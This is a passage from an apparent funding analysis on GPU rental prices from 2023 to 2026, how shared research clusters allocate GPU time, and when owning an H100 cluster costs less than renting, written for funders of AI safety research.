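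The height of the 2023 peak is uncertain. IntuitionLabs quotes about $7.50 per GPU-hour for Amazon that year, but Amazon now charges $6.88 after a 44% cut in June 2025, which implies about $12.30 before the cut. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) dates an $8 peak to late 2024, but SemiAnalysis had on-demand H100s at around $3 by then, so the $8 is more likely a 2023 price. Contract prices for 2023 are also uncertain. Latent Space reported $4 or more for long commitments, which suggests that a small buyer may well have paid more than SemiAnalysis's range.

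### Why rents fell until late 2025

Rents fell mainly because supply caught up with demand. Chips ordered during the 2023 shortage arrived, and more than 300 providers entered the market, according to Crosley. Providers with idle GPUs then cut prices to rent them out. Cudo Compute, a small cloud company, reportedly lowered its price to $1.80 in June 2025, and the marketplace Vast.ai briefly offered H100s at $1.49 that July.

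GPU providers also began to face competition from their own customers. Some companies that had signed long contracts in 2023 later needed fewer GPUs than they were paying for, and they resold the spare hours, as Latent Space described in 2024. They could undercut the providers they were renting from because almost any price was better than nothing.

Newer chips put further downward pressure on prices. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200, do the same work at a much lower cost than the H100. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, most people in the industry therefore expected H100 rental prices to drop considerably as Blackwell machines came into use. Financial analysts criticised cloud companies for assuming in their accounts that a GPU would last six years.

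### Why they rose in 2026

Demand grew faster than the supply of new machines. SemiAnalysis attributes much of this to AI agents, which carry out long tasks by calling a model repeatedly, often with many copies running at once. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in about a quarter, largely because of its coding agent. More companies were also running open-weight models on GPUs they owned or rented, and image and video generators added to demand.

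Supply was also constrained. Contract prices for some types of memory were on track to reach four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the added memory cost, and some cloud companies responded by delaying or abandoning new clusters. The large AI companies kept renewing their H100 contracts, so those machines didn't return to the market when newer ones arrived.

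SemiAnalysis reported that by March 2026 it was almost impossible to rent an H100, H200 or B200 for any length of time. Half of the providers it asked for 64 H100s or H200s, the number Eric Jonas had wanted in 2023, were sold out. Some of the larger specialist clouds had stopped renting out single nodes, which is what most safety projects need. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

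SemiAnalysis helps AI companies find GPUs and sells price data to investors, so it benefits when people worry about supply. But it also published its contract prices while they fell for more than two years before this. The shortage also lasted. In September, *ClusterMAX 3.0*, SemiAnalysis's review of cloud companies, said that GPU supply "has gone to zero" (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026). This is an exaggeration, since customers were still completing rentals in October, but it suggests that the summer's new capacity hadn't ended the shortage.

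Meanwhile, using other companies' models got cheaper. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) attributes this to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. A safety project that only needs a model's answers may therefore have cost less in 2026, while one that trains models or studies their internals cost more. A funder that raises every compute budget by the same percentage will overfund some projects and underfund others.

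### How the indexes work and why they disagree

In mid-October 2026 the median advertised price was 29% higher than the price in completed rentals. Most of the gap probably comes from what each index counts. The advertised figure is the median of 36 listed rates from 34 providers, so a company that rents out ten GPUs can count as much as one that rents out ten thousand. The index of completed rentals covers only specialist clouds and gives more weight to larger rentals, whose buyers tend to get better prices. EconoTimes warns against comparing the two directly. Someone with a $10,000 grant should probably budget at the advertised rate, which would buy about 2,800 GPU-hours, compared with 3,650 at the completed-rental price.

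SemiAnalysis bases its one-year index on a monthly survey of more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers, and checks the answers against transactions. It uses a survey because most rentals by value are private contracts of six months or longer, which have no public prices to collect automatically. However, outsiders can't check the survey answers.

SemiAnalysis also publishes an hourly composite, which combines the survey with prices from clouds and marketplaces. This index hardly moved during the shortage, going from $2.90 in August 2025 to $2.80 in March 2026, while the midpoint for one-year contracts rose from $1.75 to $2.35. The composite gives extra weight to the largest clouds, blends in each new survey result gradually and excludes implausibly large price jumps. These rules keep out errors, but they may also make the index slow to reflect a real jump.

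Advertised prices are often slow to change too. On-demand providers tend to leave a price alone until their machines are nearly full or too many are idle. Contract prices were rising by late January 2026, but some of the big increases in advertised prices came between August and October. Over those months, Runpod's standard H100 went from $3.29 to $3.99, and Amazon's prepaid blocks of H100 time went from $5.19 to $5.97. The later increases may partly reflect new demand. Even so, a funder watching only the websites would have noticed the shortage months late, and could not have rented sold-out GPUs at the advertised prices in the meantime.

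吳 (2026) reports in *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* that Platts, S&P Global's commodity-pricing business, began publishing daily price assessments for the H100, H200, B200 and B300 on 1 December 2026. These may make prices easier to compare. Platts gives separate prices for on-demand machines and for cheaper ones that the provider can take back, and quotes each price both per GPU-hour and per million tokens of output.

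### Other chips, and prices at the end of 2026

Newer chips became expensive much faster than old ones. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives these prices for 28 November:

| Chip | Price per GPU-hour | Change over the week |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | up 2.1% |
| H200 | $6.88 | up 14.7% |
| B200 | $9.52 | up 4.7% |
| B300 | $10.85 | down 5.7% |

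EconoTimes doesn't name the index behind these "implied" prices, so they don't belong in any column of the H100 series. They also fit poorly with other figures. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reported on 4 December that the B200's spot price rose 28% between May and November, according to the price-tracking company Silicon Data. A November price near $9.52 would mean a May price of about $7.40, but SemiAnalysis had the B200 at $3.68 in April. These indexes almost certainly measure different parts of the market. The H200 price is also surprising because it is more than twice the H100's, and the H200 is essentially an H100 with more memory.

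A100 rental prices have fallen the furthest, from about $4 quoted by Oracle in mid-2023 to below $1 on the open market by 2025. Silicon Data's figures show that A100 and H100 prices rose more slowly than B200 prices in 2026. Safety researchers whose models fit on older chips have therefore faced smaller price increases.

There are also signs that the shortage is easing, at least for the newest chips. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX, which rents out GPUs in its data centres, cut its price for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11, presumably per GPU-hour, as Anthropic returned some. Parekh adds that American limits on Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips abroad may free more capacity for American customers. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus over a few weeks. In The Information's *Some AI Developers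 Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers say some AI startups are quietly trying to rent out machines they had reserved. Resales like these helped lower prices after 2023.

H100 rental prices hadn't started to fall by 28 November. They could fall too if customers for older chips move to cheaper Blackwell machines, but a few weeks of discounts don't establish a trend.

### What a $250,000 grant bought

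Suppose a funder awards a lab $250,000 for compute in October 2025, when one-year H100 contracts cost $1.70 per GPU-hour. The grant would buy about 147,000 hours. If the paperwork takes until March 2026 and the price is then $2.35, it would buy about 106,000, or 28% less. If each experiment needs an eight-GPU node for two weeks, the five-month delay reduces the number the lab can run from 54 to 39.

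The real loss could be greater, because providers usually rent out whole nodes. In October the lab could have rented two nodes for a year for $238,000. In March two would have cost $329,000, so the lab could have afforded only one, at $165,000. On-demand GPUs were sold out, so it might have had to wait to spend the remaining $85,000.

A lab renting on demand would have lost about as much. The grant would have bought 96,000 GPU-hours at the middle of the advertised price range for October 2025, and 71,000 at the median price a year later.

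Restoring all the lost hours in March would have taken another $95,600, or 38% of the original grant. A 25% reserve for price rises would have provided $62,500, enough to restore about two-thirds of those hours. A quick decision would have cost much less. If the funder couldn't release the money in October, it could have guaranteed the payments and let the lab sign the contract.

In earlier years, falling prices meant that a fixed grant bought more compute over time. In late 2023, $250,000 would have bought 84,000 GPU hours on a one-year contract, and a year later it would have bought 125,000. Funders therefore had little reason to worry about price clauses, which may be why so few grants seem to have them.

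### Whether to commit early or wait

By 2024, falling rental prices could support arguments both for and against buying GPUs. The argument for nonprofit ownership was that commercial owners had paid 2023 prices and were struggling to earn their money back, so a patient buyer could hope for a bargain. A nonprofit that wanted the GPUs for research also didn't need to make a profit from them. Latent Space advised its readers to rent H100s instead of buying them. If rents kept falling, the same hours would be cheaper the following year.

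Choosing between owning and renting is hard because prices can be low, which favors owning, and still be falling, which favors renting. Latent Space was right for about the next year, as average contract prices fell from $2.00 at the end of 2024 to $1.70 by the following October. The case for committing then became much stronger, but nothing in the price series showed that prices had reached the bottom.

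At the midpoint of late-2023 prices, a three-year contract for one node would have cost a safety funder about $625,000. At the $4 per GPU-hour that some providers were asking for long commitments, it would have cost $841,000. Three one-year contracts, signed in successive autumns starting in 2023, would have cost about $468,000. This cheaper plan still required signing a contract in 2023. A funder that waited and rented nothing would have saved more money but supported no experiments.

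The advice to wait was wrong in late 2025. A one-year contract for a node cost $119,000 in October 2025 and $165,000 in March 2026, if the buyer could find one. Most observers had expected rents to keep falling, so a funder that committed in October was partly lucky. Advice to always make long commitments would have been wrong for the previous two years.

It is now less clear whether funders should commit early or wait. H100 rents were still rising in late November and on-demand machines sold out quickly in February, which supports committing early. But SpaceX's price cuts, and Phillips' report that businesses' spending on AI has slowed sharply even as they use more of it, are reasons to wait. The best policy for a safety funder is probably to reserve GPUs for experiments already planned over the next six to 12 months, and to avoid signing for three years. This protects the research from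 another sudden shortage and lets the funder benefit fairly soon if prices fall.

### What a new funder should find out first

Prices for different contract lengths are the most useful evidence, because they show what buyers and sellers expect when they have to commit money. The price of a two-year contract depends on both this year's shortage and expected conditions afterwards. Between May and November 2026, the B200's spot price rose by 28%, while the price of 12-month contracts rose by 22% and that of 24-month contracts by 14%. This suggests that buyers and sellers expected part of the increase to be temporary. If two-year H100 contracts show the same pattern, a funder that can delay renting has some reason to wait.

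Long contracts aren't always cheaper, however. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that some companies were paying more than the current on-demand price to secure future GPUs. By October, long contracts were cheaper among the largest deals. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that cloud companies earned about $40 million a year per megawatt of data centre on contracts of three to six months, and a quarter to just under half of that on contracts of five years or more. Some of the long contracts may date from before the shortage, which would exaggerate the difference. A safety funder also can't order by the megawatt, and it can't learn from published prices what it would be offered, so it should ask several providers for written quotes on the same number of nodes for three, 12 and 24 months.

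Futures could give funders another way to fix a price. *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) announces that the exchange company CME Group will list H100 and B200 futures on 5 October 2026, subject to regulatory review. Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one GPU for a month. To protect a budget for 100,000 GPU-hours, a funder would buy 137 contracts. If the contracts' price index rose by 50 cents per GPU-hour, the funder would gain about $50,000 to put towards the higher rent. It would lose about the same amount if the index fell by 50 cents.

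According to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*, the futures follow on-demand prices outside the largest clouds. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* points out that this kind of protection can fail if the index doesn't follow the price the customer pays. A grantee renting from Amazon or on a one-year contract could face a much larger price increase than the index shows. Futures also pay out in money, so they wouldn't have supplied a lab with GPUs in March 2026.

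The terms of a contract can matter as much as the price. SemiAnalysis's quoted rates are for customers who pay about 25% in advance, which would be $82,000 for two nodes at $2.35. A funder should ask whether it can sublet GPUs it doesn't need, as some companies were doing in early 2026, because this limits the loss if a project ends early. It should also ask for the right to renew at the same price. SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic and Google can be ended with 90 days' notice after an initial period, according to Cape Fear Advisors. A small customer is unlikely to get that term during a shortage, but providers with unsold machines might agree to it.

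## How shared GPU time is allocated and how much goes unused

The operator of a shared cluster has to keep the GPUs busy and give them to the projects that most deserve them. How busy the GPUs are is easier to measure, and it varies widely. Meta's research clusters averaged more than 80% utilization in 2023 and 2024, while utilization of the University of Pittsburgh's GPU cluster was 50% in its 2024 financial year. Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at the other, since worthless jobs also count toward utilization.

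### Three measures of use

Utilization counts the GPU-hours assigned to users, whether or not they used the GPUs. Two other measures are the share of time the chips were active and the share of their peak arithmetic speed that the job achieved.

If jobs hold an eight-GPU node for 154 of the 192 GPU-hours in a day, its utilization is 80%. If the GPUs calculate for 100 of those hours, they are active 52% of the time. If they run at 40% of peak speed while active, they do the equivalent of 40 GPU-hours of arithmetic at full speed, or 21% of the day's maximum.

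The third figure, the share of peak speed reached, is low even in well-run training. *SAKURAONE* (2026), which describes a cluster of about 800 H100s, reports a test that trained a GPT-3-sized model on 256 of them. The profiled GPU spent 82% of the time calculating, 16% exchanging data and 2% idle, yet the run reached only 38% of peak speed. Generating text usually reaches an even lower share because the GPU spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) leaves this measure out because it is hard to apply to a cluster that runs many kinds of job, and a safety funder should probably ignore it too.

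The second measure depends heavily on the tool used. Nvidia's standard monitoring program, nvidia-smi, counts a GPU as active whenever any part of it is running. An A100 has 108 processing units, so a job that uses only one of them can appear as 100% active. In *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026) avoided this problem at Princeton by recording, ten times a second, how many of the units were working.

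### What research clusters have measured

The most recent figures come from *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026), for which Lei, Fernandez and colleagues took readings from 756 GPUs in an academic AI cluster every second for 31 days. They looked mainly at jobs of two hours or more and counted a GPU as active even at low levels of use, such as 5% of its computing capacity.

| Source | Cluster and period | Measure | Result |
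|---|---|---|---|
| Kokolis and colleagues | Meta, two clusters with 24,000 A100s, 11 months in 2023–24 | Utilization | 83% and 85% |
| Pitt's Center for Research Computing | University of Pittsburgh, financial year 2024 | Utilization | 50% |
| Lei and colleagues | 756 academic GPUs, February to March 2026 | Time active during long jobs | 61% |
| Sheinberg and colleagues | Princeton, 319 A100s, ten days in autumn 2024 | Average share of processing units working | 29% |
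| *SAKURAONE* | About 800 H100s, December 2024 to March 2025 | Activity in the median job | 98% on 17 to 32 nodes, 23% on one node |

The Meta and Pittsburgh figures, which presumably both count assigned hours, matter most to the argument about pooling. CAIS's cluster may have needed 68% utilization to be cheaper than on-demand rental at $2 per GPU-hour. Meta's utilization was above that level and Pittsburgh's was below it. But Meta always had more work waiting than it had GPUs, and jobs on 256 or more GPUs took up two-thirds of the time on its larger cluster. A safety cluster has fewer jobs of that size to keep it busy.

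High utilization also means longer queues. In the simplest textbook model, with one machine and jobs arriving at random, the average wait is the length of one average job when the machine is busy 50% of the time, four jobs at 80%, and nine at 90%. Waits are much shorter at the same utilization when many machines share one queue, which is the mathematical argument for pooling.

At Princeton, the median wait was nearly two hours for jobs on one GPU and two days for jobs on several, yet on average less than a third of the chips' processing units were working. These figures are weak evidence about people who work on language models, because chemistry and chemical engineering accounted for 61% of the GPU time reserved and computer science for only 5%.

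The one-node jobs in *SAKURAONE* are probably a better comparison. They came from a project to build a medical language model, and many prepared data or tested models, tasks that often leave the GPU idle while other parts of the machine work. They made up 77% of that project's jobs but less than 2% of its GPU time, so little was wasted overall. The same idleness would waste a larger share of a safety cluster, where small jobs take up much more of the GPU time.

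Idle time within a job isn't by itself a reason to avoid pooling GPUs, because the same code would leave a rented GPU idle too. The researcher pays for idle time on a rented node, while on a free cluster it makes other people wait. Giving every researcher a private machine is probably worse than either. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) gives an expected, not measured, figure of below 30% for typical activity on such machines, because academics work in bursts.

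### Why assigned GPUs do nothing

Interactive sessions waste the most GPU time. A researcher working in a notebook runs a few lines of code, then thinks about the result while the GPU stays reserved. *NotebookOS* (2025) found that GPUs reserved for such sessions were idle more than 81% of the time, and nearly 70% of them were idle for the entire session. Stanford limits this waste on its 40-GPU HAI cluster by allowing each user one interactive job, on one GPU, for at most 24 hours, according to Stanford Computer Science's *HAI Compute Cluster*.

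Many other pauses come from moving data. Lei and colleagues found that in long jobs, GPUs were idle with a program loaded for 15% of the time and had no program loaded for another 24%, for example because the job was still downloading a model. About half of the pauses in running programs followed heavy traffic between the main processor and the GPU, and 17% followed heavy network traffic, which may include reading from shared storage. CAIS's storage problems in 2023 were probably of this kind. The researchers couldn't see users' code, so they inferred these causes from what happened just before each pause.

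The idle time was also concentrated in relatively few jobs. Fifteen percent of the long jobs were idle for more than half of their running time, so a support engineer could recover a lot of GPU time by contacting the people who ran those jobs.

Users also often request the wrong resources. At Princeton, only about a fifth of jobs had run times within a factor of two of the time requested. About a third hit their time limit, which wastes the whole run if the user hasn't saved any progress. Some users request too few CPU cores to supply the GPU with work fast enough. *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (2026) found people on a university teaching cluster requesting a single core for four or eight H100s. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) says its default is two cores per GPU, while Empire AI automatically reserves 12. Users who don't know to change the CAIS default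 may be slowing down their jobs.

Hardware failures are mostly a problem for very large runs. At Meta they hit only 0.2% of jobs, but those jobs accounted for 18.7% of GPU time. The expected time between failures was eight hours for a job on 1,024 GPUs and 48 days for a job on one node. Operators still need some spare machines. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Jha, Narayanaswami and colleagues, 2025) used error records from the Delta supercomputer to project that larger systems would need 5% to 20% extra capacity to cover failures.

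Cancelled jobs took up 73.5% of GPU time in *SAKURAONE*, mainly because researchers set a generous limit on training and cancelled the job once the model stopped improving. An operator who counted these early stops as waste would be penalising good practice.

The next job may be unable to use the GPUs that are unallocated. For example, a job that needs eight GPUs on one node can't use eight that are spread across eight nodes. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) cites a study of Alibaba's clusters that attributes idle capacity mainly to problems like this, including unallocated GPUs on machines with no spare CPU cores.

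There is little evidence on how conference deadlines affect cluster use, though people often mention them. *A Green(er) World for A.I* (2023) plotted the monthly power use of an MIT cluster against the number of deadlines, but cautions that this doesn't establish a connection. Monthly figures are also too coarse to show a rush in the final week before a deadline. Deadlines could still be a serious problem for a small safety cluster.

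Running several jobs on one GPU could recover some of the lost capacity. More than 70% of Princeton's jobs used less than a fifth of the GPU's memory. A seven-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes, so an 80-gigabyte GPU could hold five copies. Nvidia's software can divide a GPU between jobs, but the jobs may slow each other down, and one that runs out of memory can disrupt the rest.

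### How projects get in

Operators usually allocate GPU time in two steps, first admitting projects and then ordering their jobs. Stanford's HAI cluster admits projects by merit review, and applicants need a faculty member's support. CAIS limited new outside access to Schmidt Sciences grantees. Pittsburgh is developing clusters that research groups buy and the university runs. Everyone else on campus can use them first come, first served when the owners don't need them.

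Merit review takes time and rewards people who write good proposals. Allocating time from a funder's list takes little work because someone has already vetted the projects, but it excludes everyone the funder overlooked. First come, first served is the quickest method, but it ignores the value of the projects.

Many clusters allocate time mainly by affiliation. Empire AI doesn't allow external collaborators, according to University at Buffalo's *Empire AI Cluster Information*. The Kempner Institute's 2024–25 guidelines divide its cluster by status, with 70% for directors, investigators and those associate faculty who have paid towards the cluster, 12% for graduate fellows, 11% for research fellows, 6% for other associate faculty and 1% for undergraduates. These shares are easy to administer, but they don't depend on the merit of a particular experiment.

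Shared clusters give their contributors different kinds of access. Pittsburgh guarantees owners access on demand, in proportion to their investment, and interrupts other people's jobs to provide it. Kempner gives contributors a larger average share but no priority. Under terms that took effect in July 2025, it accepts contributions of at least $300,000 in money instead of machines, and it keeps the equipment if the contributor leaves Harvard. Pittsburgh's terms would better suit a safety lab that needs GPUs in a particular week.

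### How the scheduler orders jobs

By default, Slurm, the scheduling program that CAIS and most of these clusters use, runs jobs in the order they arrive. One lab could then block everyone else for days by submitting a thousand jobs at once. Fair-share scheduling prevents this by lowering the priority of groups that have recently used more than their share.

Slurm's classic formula gives each lab a score, F = 2^(−U/S), where S is the share of the cluster promised to the lab and U is the lab's share of recent use. A lab that has used nothing scores 1, and one that has used exactly its share scores 0.5. Suppose two labs are each entitled to half of a cluster, but one has used 75% of the recent GPU time and the other 25%. The first scores 2^(−1.5), or about 0.35, and the second scores 2^(−0.5), or about 0.71.

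The effect depends on how much weight the operator gives this score. Arias, in *The Empire AI Alpha Fairshare and Performance Model*, lists up to 50,000 priority points for fair share, 10,000 for time spent waiting and 5,000 for job size. With the classic formula, the second lab would be about 17,700 points ahead on fair share. The first lab could gain at most 15,000 from waiting and job size, so the second lab's job would go first however long the first lab's had waited.

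Since version 19.05, Slurm has used the Fair Tree method by default. It ranks the labs and then the users within each lab. Everyone in a higher-ranked lab scores above everyone in a lower-ranked one, according to SchedMD's *Fair Tree Fairshare Algorithm*. A student who has never run a job may therefore have low priority because the rest of the lab has used the cluster heavily.

Past use counts for less over time, and the operator chooses how fast it fades. Arizona State University halves the weight of past use every week, according to ASU Research Computing's *Slurm Fairshare Score*. A lab that used 64 GPUs for a week (10,752 GPU-hours) would have about 670 hours counted against it four weeks later. If the weight halved every day, 96.9% of it would disappear within five days, according to *User wise Fairshare configuration* (2025) from SchedMD, the company behind Slurm. Fast fading suits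 labs that need many GPUs occasionally, but it also lets heavy users return to the front of the queue sooner.

Backfilling puts small jobs into the gaps that large ones create. Suppose the next job needs 64 GPUs, 40 are free, and the other 24 will be free in ten hours. The scheduler can start any job that fits on the 40 GPUs and has a time limit of ten hours or less, which uses up to 400 GPU-hours that would otherwise be idle. This relies on the time limits users request. A six-hour experiment submitted with a 24-hour limit can't run in that gap, so Princeton's poor time estimates lead directly to longer queues.

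Preemption means stopping a running job so that a more important one can use its GPUs. Meta allows this only after a job has run for two hours. Kokolis and colleagues assume that large jobs save their progress hourly, in which case each interruption loses half an hour of work on average. But one 1,024-GPU job at Meta crashed and restarted 35 times, and its restarts interrupted other jobs 548 times.

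A gentler version gives idle machines to people who accept that their jobs may be interrupted. NC State University opens research groups' idle machines to anyone's jobs of under two hours, and is testing an interruptible queue for longer ones (*Slurm Partitions and Resources*). This suits safety evaluations well because a researcher can split thousands of test questions into short batches.

### One large run against many small experiments

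Caps stop one person from filling a cluster, but their effects depend on what they limit. The Kempner figures come from the Kempner Institute's *Cluster Usage Policies*. The Center for AI Safety's guidance on access and running jobs includes no caps or priority weights.

| Cluster | Limit per user | Limit per group | Longest ordinary job | Route for bigger jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kempner | 16 GPUs | 96 GPUs per lab account | Two days | Uncapped queue with preemption, or a reservation |
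| Empire AI Alpha (192 GPUs) | 30 running jobs, 200 including those waiting | 96 GPUs per institution | None given | None given |
| Stanford HAI (40 GPUs) | 8 GPUs | 16 GPUs per team | Three days | Low-priority queue with preemption, up to 14 days |
| CAIS (80 GPUs) | None given | None given | None given | None given |

Two labs could each need 10,752 GPU-hours, one to train a single model on 64 GPUs for a week and the other to run 896 small experiments, each on one GPU for 12 hours.

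At Kempner, the large run would exceed the cap for one user. On 16 GPUs, it would take at least 28 days, split into 14 jobs that each resume from the last saved state. This is slow but feasible, because 16 H100s have just enough memory to train a 70-billion-parameter model. Four lab members could finish the small experiments in a week if each ran a quarter of them on 16 GPUs. Each member would have to be doing their own research, because Kempner forbids running jobs for others.

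Empire AI's limits have the opposite effect. The large run fits within the institution's 96 GPUs and takes a week once 64 are free. A researcher who submits each small experiment as a separate job can run only 30 at a time, so the whole set takes 15 days. Bundling several experiments into one job easily gets around this, but a newcomer may not think of it.

The large run would take up eight of the CAIS cluster's ten nodes, leaving two for everyone else. Fair-share scheduling wouldn't help the other users much until the run finished, because it determines which job starts next but doesn't stop running jobs. A cluster of that size needs either a cap on such runs or an agreed date for them.

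### Swaps, prices and reserved weeks

Tradable allowances would let labs exchange GPU time. If ten labs shared 80 GPUs equally, each would have eight. A lab with a deadline in May could borrow seven other labs' GPUs for a week, run on 64, and return the time in June. Fair-share scheduling already does something similar automatically by giving a lab higher priority later if it leaves GPUs idle now. Trading would add a guaranteed date for labs with deadlines. It would achieve little if all ten labs wanted the same week, and allowing sales for cash could move GPU time out of safety research.

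Internal prices discourage people from holding GPUs they don't need. The Guangzhou campus of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology charges 4.8 yuan per GPU-hour at low priority, 7.5 at medium and 12 for emergencies, according to its *Cluster Partitions*. Charging real money would favour rich labs, but a safety funder could give each project a budget of points instead. The priority each lab chose would then show how urgently it wanted GPUs, though not how important its work was.

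Reserved weeks are the simplest way to fit in large runs. Kempner lets researchers propose new, time-limited projects that need more GPUs than they could get elsewhere at Harvard, and a committee decides. It may schedule these reservations outside the two weeks before major conference deadlines, which spreads out demand. The main risk is that the team isn't ready when its reservation begins. If it starts two days late on 64 GPUs, 3,072 GPU-hours go unused unless the operator lets interruptible jobs fill the gap.

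The best arrangement for a safety cluster of about 80 GPUs is probably fair-share scheduling with a modest cap, an uncapped interruptible queue, and a few reserved weeks a year. A system of points and trading would take staff time that such a small operator could better spend helping users.

### Who should judge safety value

Someone has to judge which safety experiments are important, because this can't be reduced to a scheduling rule. The operator's staff know the users and their work, but at CAIS they also compete with outside groups for the same GPUs. Relying on one funder's list makes access depend heavily on that funder's tastes. AI companies make these judgements too. The first criterion in Thinking Machines' *Safety Research Grants* is how directly a proposal addresses important problems. The company promises to review proposals within a week of the deadline, which is very quick,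 but it means that a seller of AI services is judging the research.

A panel of outside researchers seems the best choice for a cluster that serves many groups, though it would be slower and its members would often disagree, partly because the field has no settled view of which problems matter most. The panel could set each project's share twice a year and let the scheduler decide the order of jobs. It could also reserve perhaps a fifth of the time for newcomers, with only a light check, so that people with unfashionable ideas have another way to get access.

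The panel's judgement would also need testing. Kempner requires faculty who use its cluster to report each year on their projects and publications. A safety cluster could require the same and have reviewers rate the finished work without knowing how many GPU-hours it used. If small projects consistently produced more good research per GPU-hour than large ones, the panel should give small projects a larger share.

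### What operators would have to publish

The Center for AI Safety's published counts of papers and users don't measure how busy the GPUs were or how long people waited. Sweden's national computing service provides some indication of demand. Researchers asked for 171,500 GPU-hours a month on its Alvis cluster, which had 87,120 available, according to NAISS's *SNIC AI/ML 2020*. A cluster with that much excess demand can still have idle GPUs if successful applicants don't use their allocated time.

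A monthly table would answer most of the questions about a safety cluster:

- GPU-hours available, assigned to jobs and active, with the definition of "active"
- GPU-hours used by the operator's own staff and by each outside project
- typical and longest waits for jobs of different sizes, with the weeks before conference deadlines shown separately
- time requested and time used
- applications received, accepted and turned away, and the reasons

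Funders could then calculate the cost of each GPU-hour used and check whether outside groups got the share they were promised. To compare the cluster with cash funding, they would also need cash grantees' records of GPU requests and prices from the same months.

The privacy risk of publishing usage data is manageable. MIT released detailed logs from its system in *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (2021), and *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) reports that more than 2.1 terabytes were available by the following year with identifying details removed. On a cluster with 150 users, an outsider might still recognise a lab from the size and timing of its jobs, so a safety operator should publish monthly totals and keep the logs private.

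Collecting the data would take few resources. Slurm can supply the figures on jobs and wait times. Sheinberg and colleagues have released their program for measuring chip activity as free software, and it uses less than 1% of one processor core on a four-GPU node.

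## When owning costs less than renting

A cluster of 64 H100s costs its owner roughly $2.00 per available GPU-hour. Renters were paying about $2.74 per H100-hour in mid-October 2026, so owning was cheaper only for a lab that could keep its GPUs busy at least 73% of the time. With 256 GPUs, the threshold drops to about 60%. Both thresholds depend heavily on how long the GPUs stay useful, their resale value and how many people it takes to run them.

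### The formula

The yearly cost of an owned GPU has four parts. The GPU loses value, and its owner also pays for power and space, for maintenance, and for staff. In symbols:

C = (P − R) / N + H + M + S / G

P is the purchase price of one GPU with its share of the server and network, and R is its resale price after N years. H is the yearly cost of power and hosting, and M is the yearly cost of maintenance. S is the yearly staff cost for the whole cluster, which has G GPUs.

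A year has 8,760 hours, so C divided by 8,760 is the cost per available hour. Dividing that by the hourly on-demand price gives the break-even utilization. *Quantitative analysis of the value of investment in research facilities* (2025) similarly adds up the costs of purchase, maintenance, administrators' salaries, power and space for university clusters. It cites a 2018 comparison in which universities' own clusters were cheaper than the cloud for typical cluster work, but that result is too old to establish whether owning H100s is cheaper than renting them.

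A break-even calculation should count only the hours that the lab would otherwise have rented. Researchers with free access to GPUs run jobs that nobody would have paid $2.74 an hour for, so a cluster can be 80% busy and still cost more than renting.

A reserved contract charges for idle hours too, so a buyer can compare its hourly price directly with the cost per available hour.

### A worked example

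Suppose a nonprofit buys 64 H100s, which fill eight nodes, and uses them for four years. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) puts the price of an H100 bought in late 2023 at $40,000, including its share of the server, network and storage. In November 2025, ASU Research Computing's *Rates and Services* listed a server with four H100s at $154,495, or about $38,600 per GPU, excluding networking between servers. Prices may be higher now. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) gives $300,000 to $460,000 for Nvidia's own eight-H100 system, or $37,500 to $57,500 per GPU.

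The other inputs are illustrative. The nonprofit sells the GPUs for 20% of what it paid, spends $2,800 a year per GPU on power and hosting and $2,000 on maintenance, and employs one and a half engineers at $200,000 each. Zeoli estimates that power and space cost about 40 cents an hour, slightly more than the hosting figure used here. Paying that rate all year would add 8 cents to the hourly cost.

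| Part of the cost | Per GPU per year | Per available hour |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in value: ($40,000 − $8,000) ÷ 4 | $8,000 | $0.91 |
| Power and hosting | $2,800 | $0.32 |
| Maintenance | $2,000 | $0.23 |
| Staff: $300,000 ÷ 64 | $4,688 | $0.54 |
| Total | $17,488 | $2.00 |

Owning costs $2.00 per GPU-hour and renting costs $2.74, so owning breaks even at 73% utilization. The University of Pittsburgh's GPU cluster ran at 50% and Meta's research cluster at 85%, so a safety cluster could plausibly fall above or below that threshold. The 64 GPUs cost about $1.12 million a year regardless of how much they are used. At 50% utilization, renting the same hours would have cost $768,000, so owning costs about $351,000 more a year. At 85%, owning saves about $187,000 a year.

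This leaves out the cost of capital, meaning what the money would have earned elsewhere. The nonprofit pays $2.56 million at the start and gets $512,000 back at the end, so on average it has about $1.54 million tied up in GPUs. If a foundation could have earned 5% on that money, ownership costs another 14 cents per hour and the break-even rises to 78%. At 10%, the break-even rises to 83%.

Ownership looks better against a reserved contract. One-year H100 contracts cost $2.35 per GPU-hour in March 2026, more than the $2.13 that ownership costs with capital at 5%. A rented cluster also needs somebody to run the queue and help users. If that takes one engineer, it adds 36 cents per GPU-hour, bringing the total to $2.71. But in October 2025, contracts cost $1.70, so the total was $2.06, slightly less than owning. Owning is also a four-year bet on rents, while a one-year contract commits the renter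 for only one.

### What changes the result

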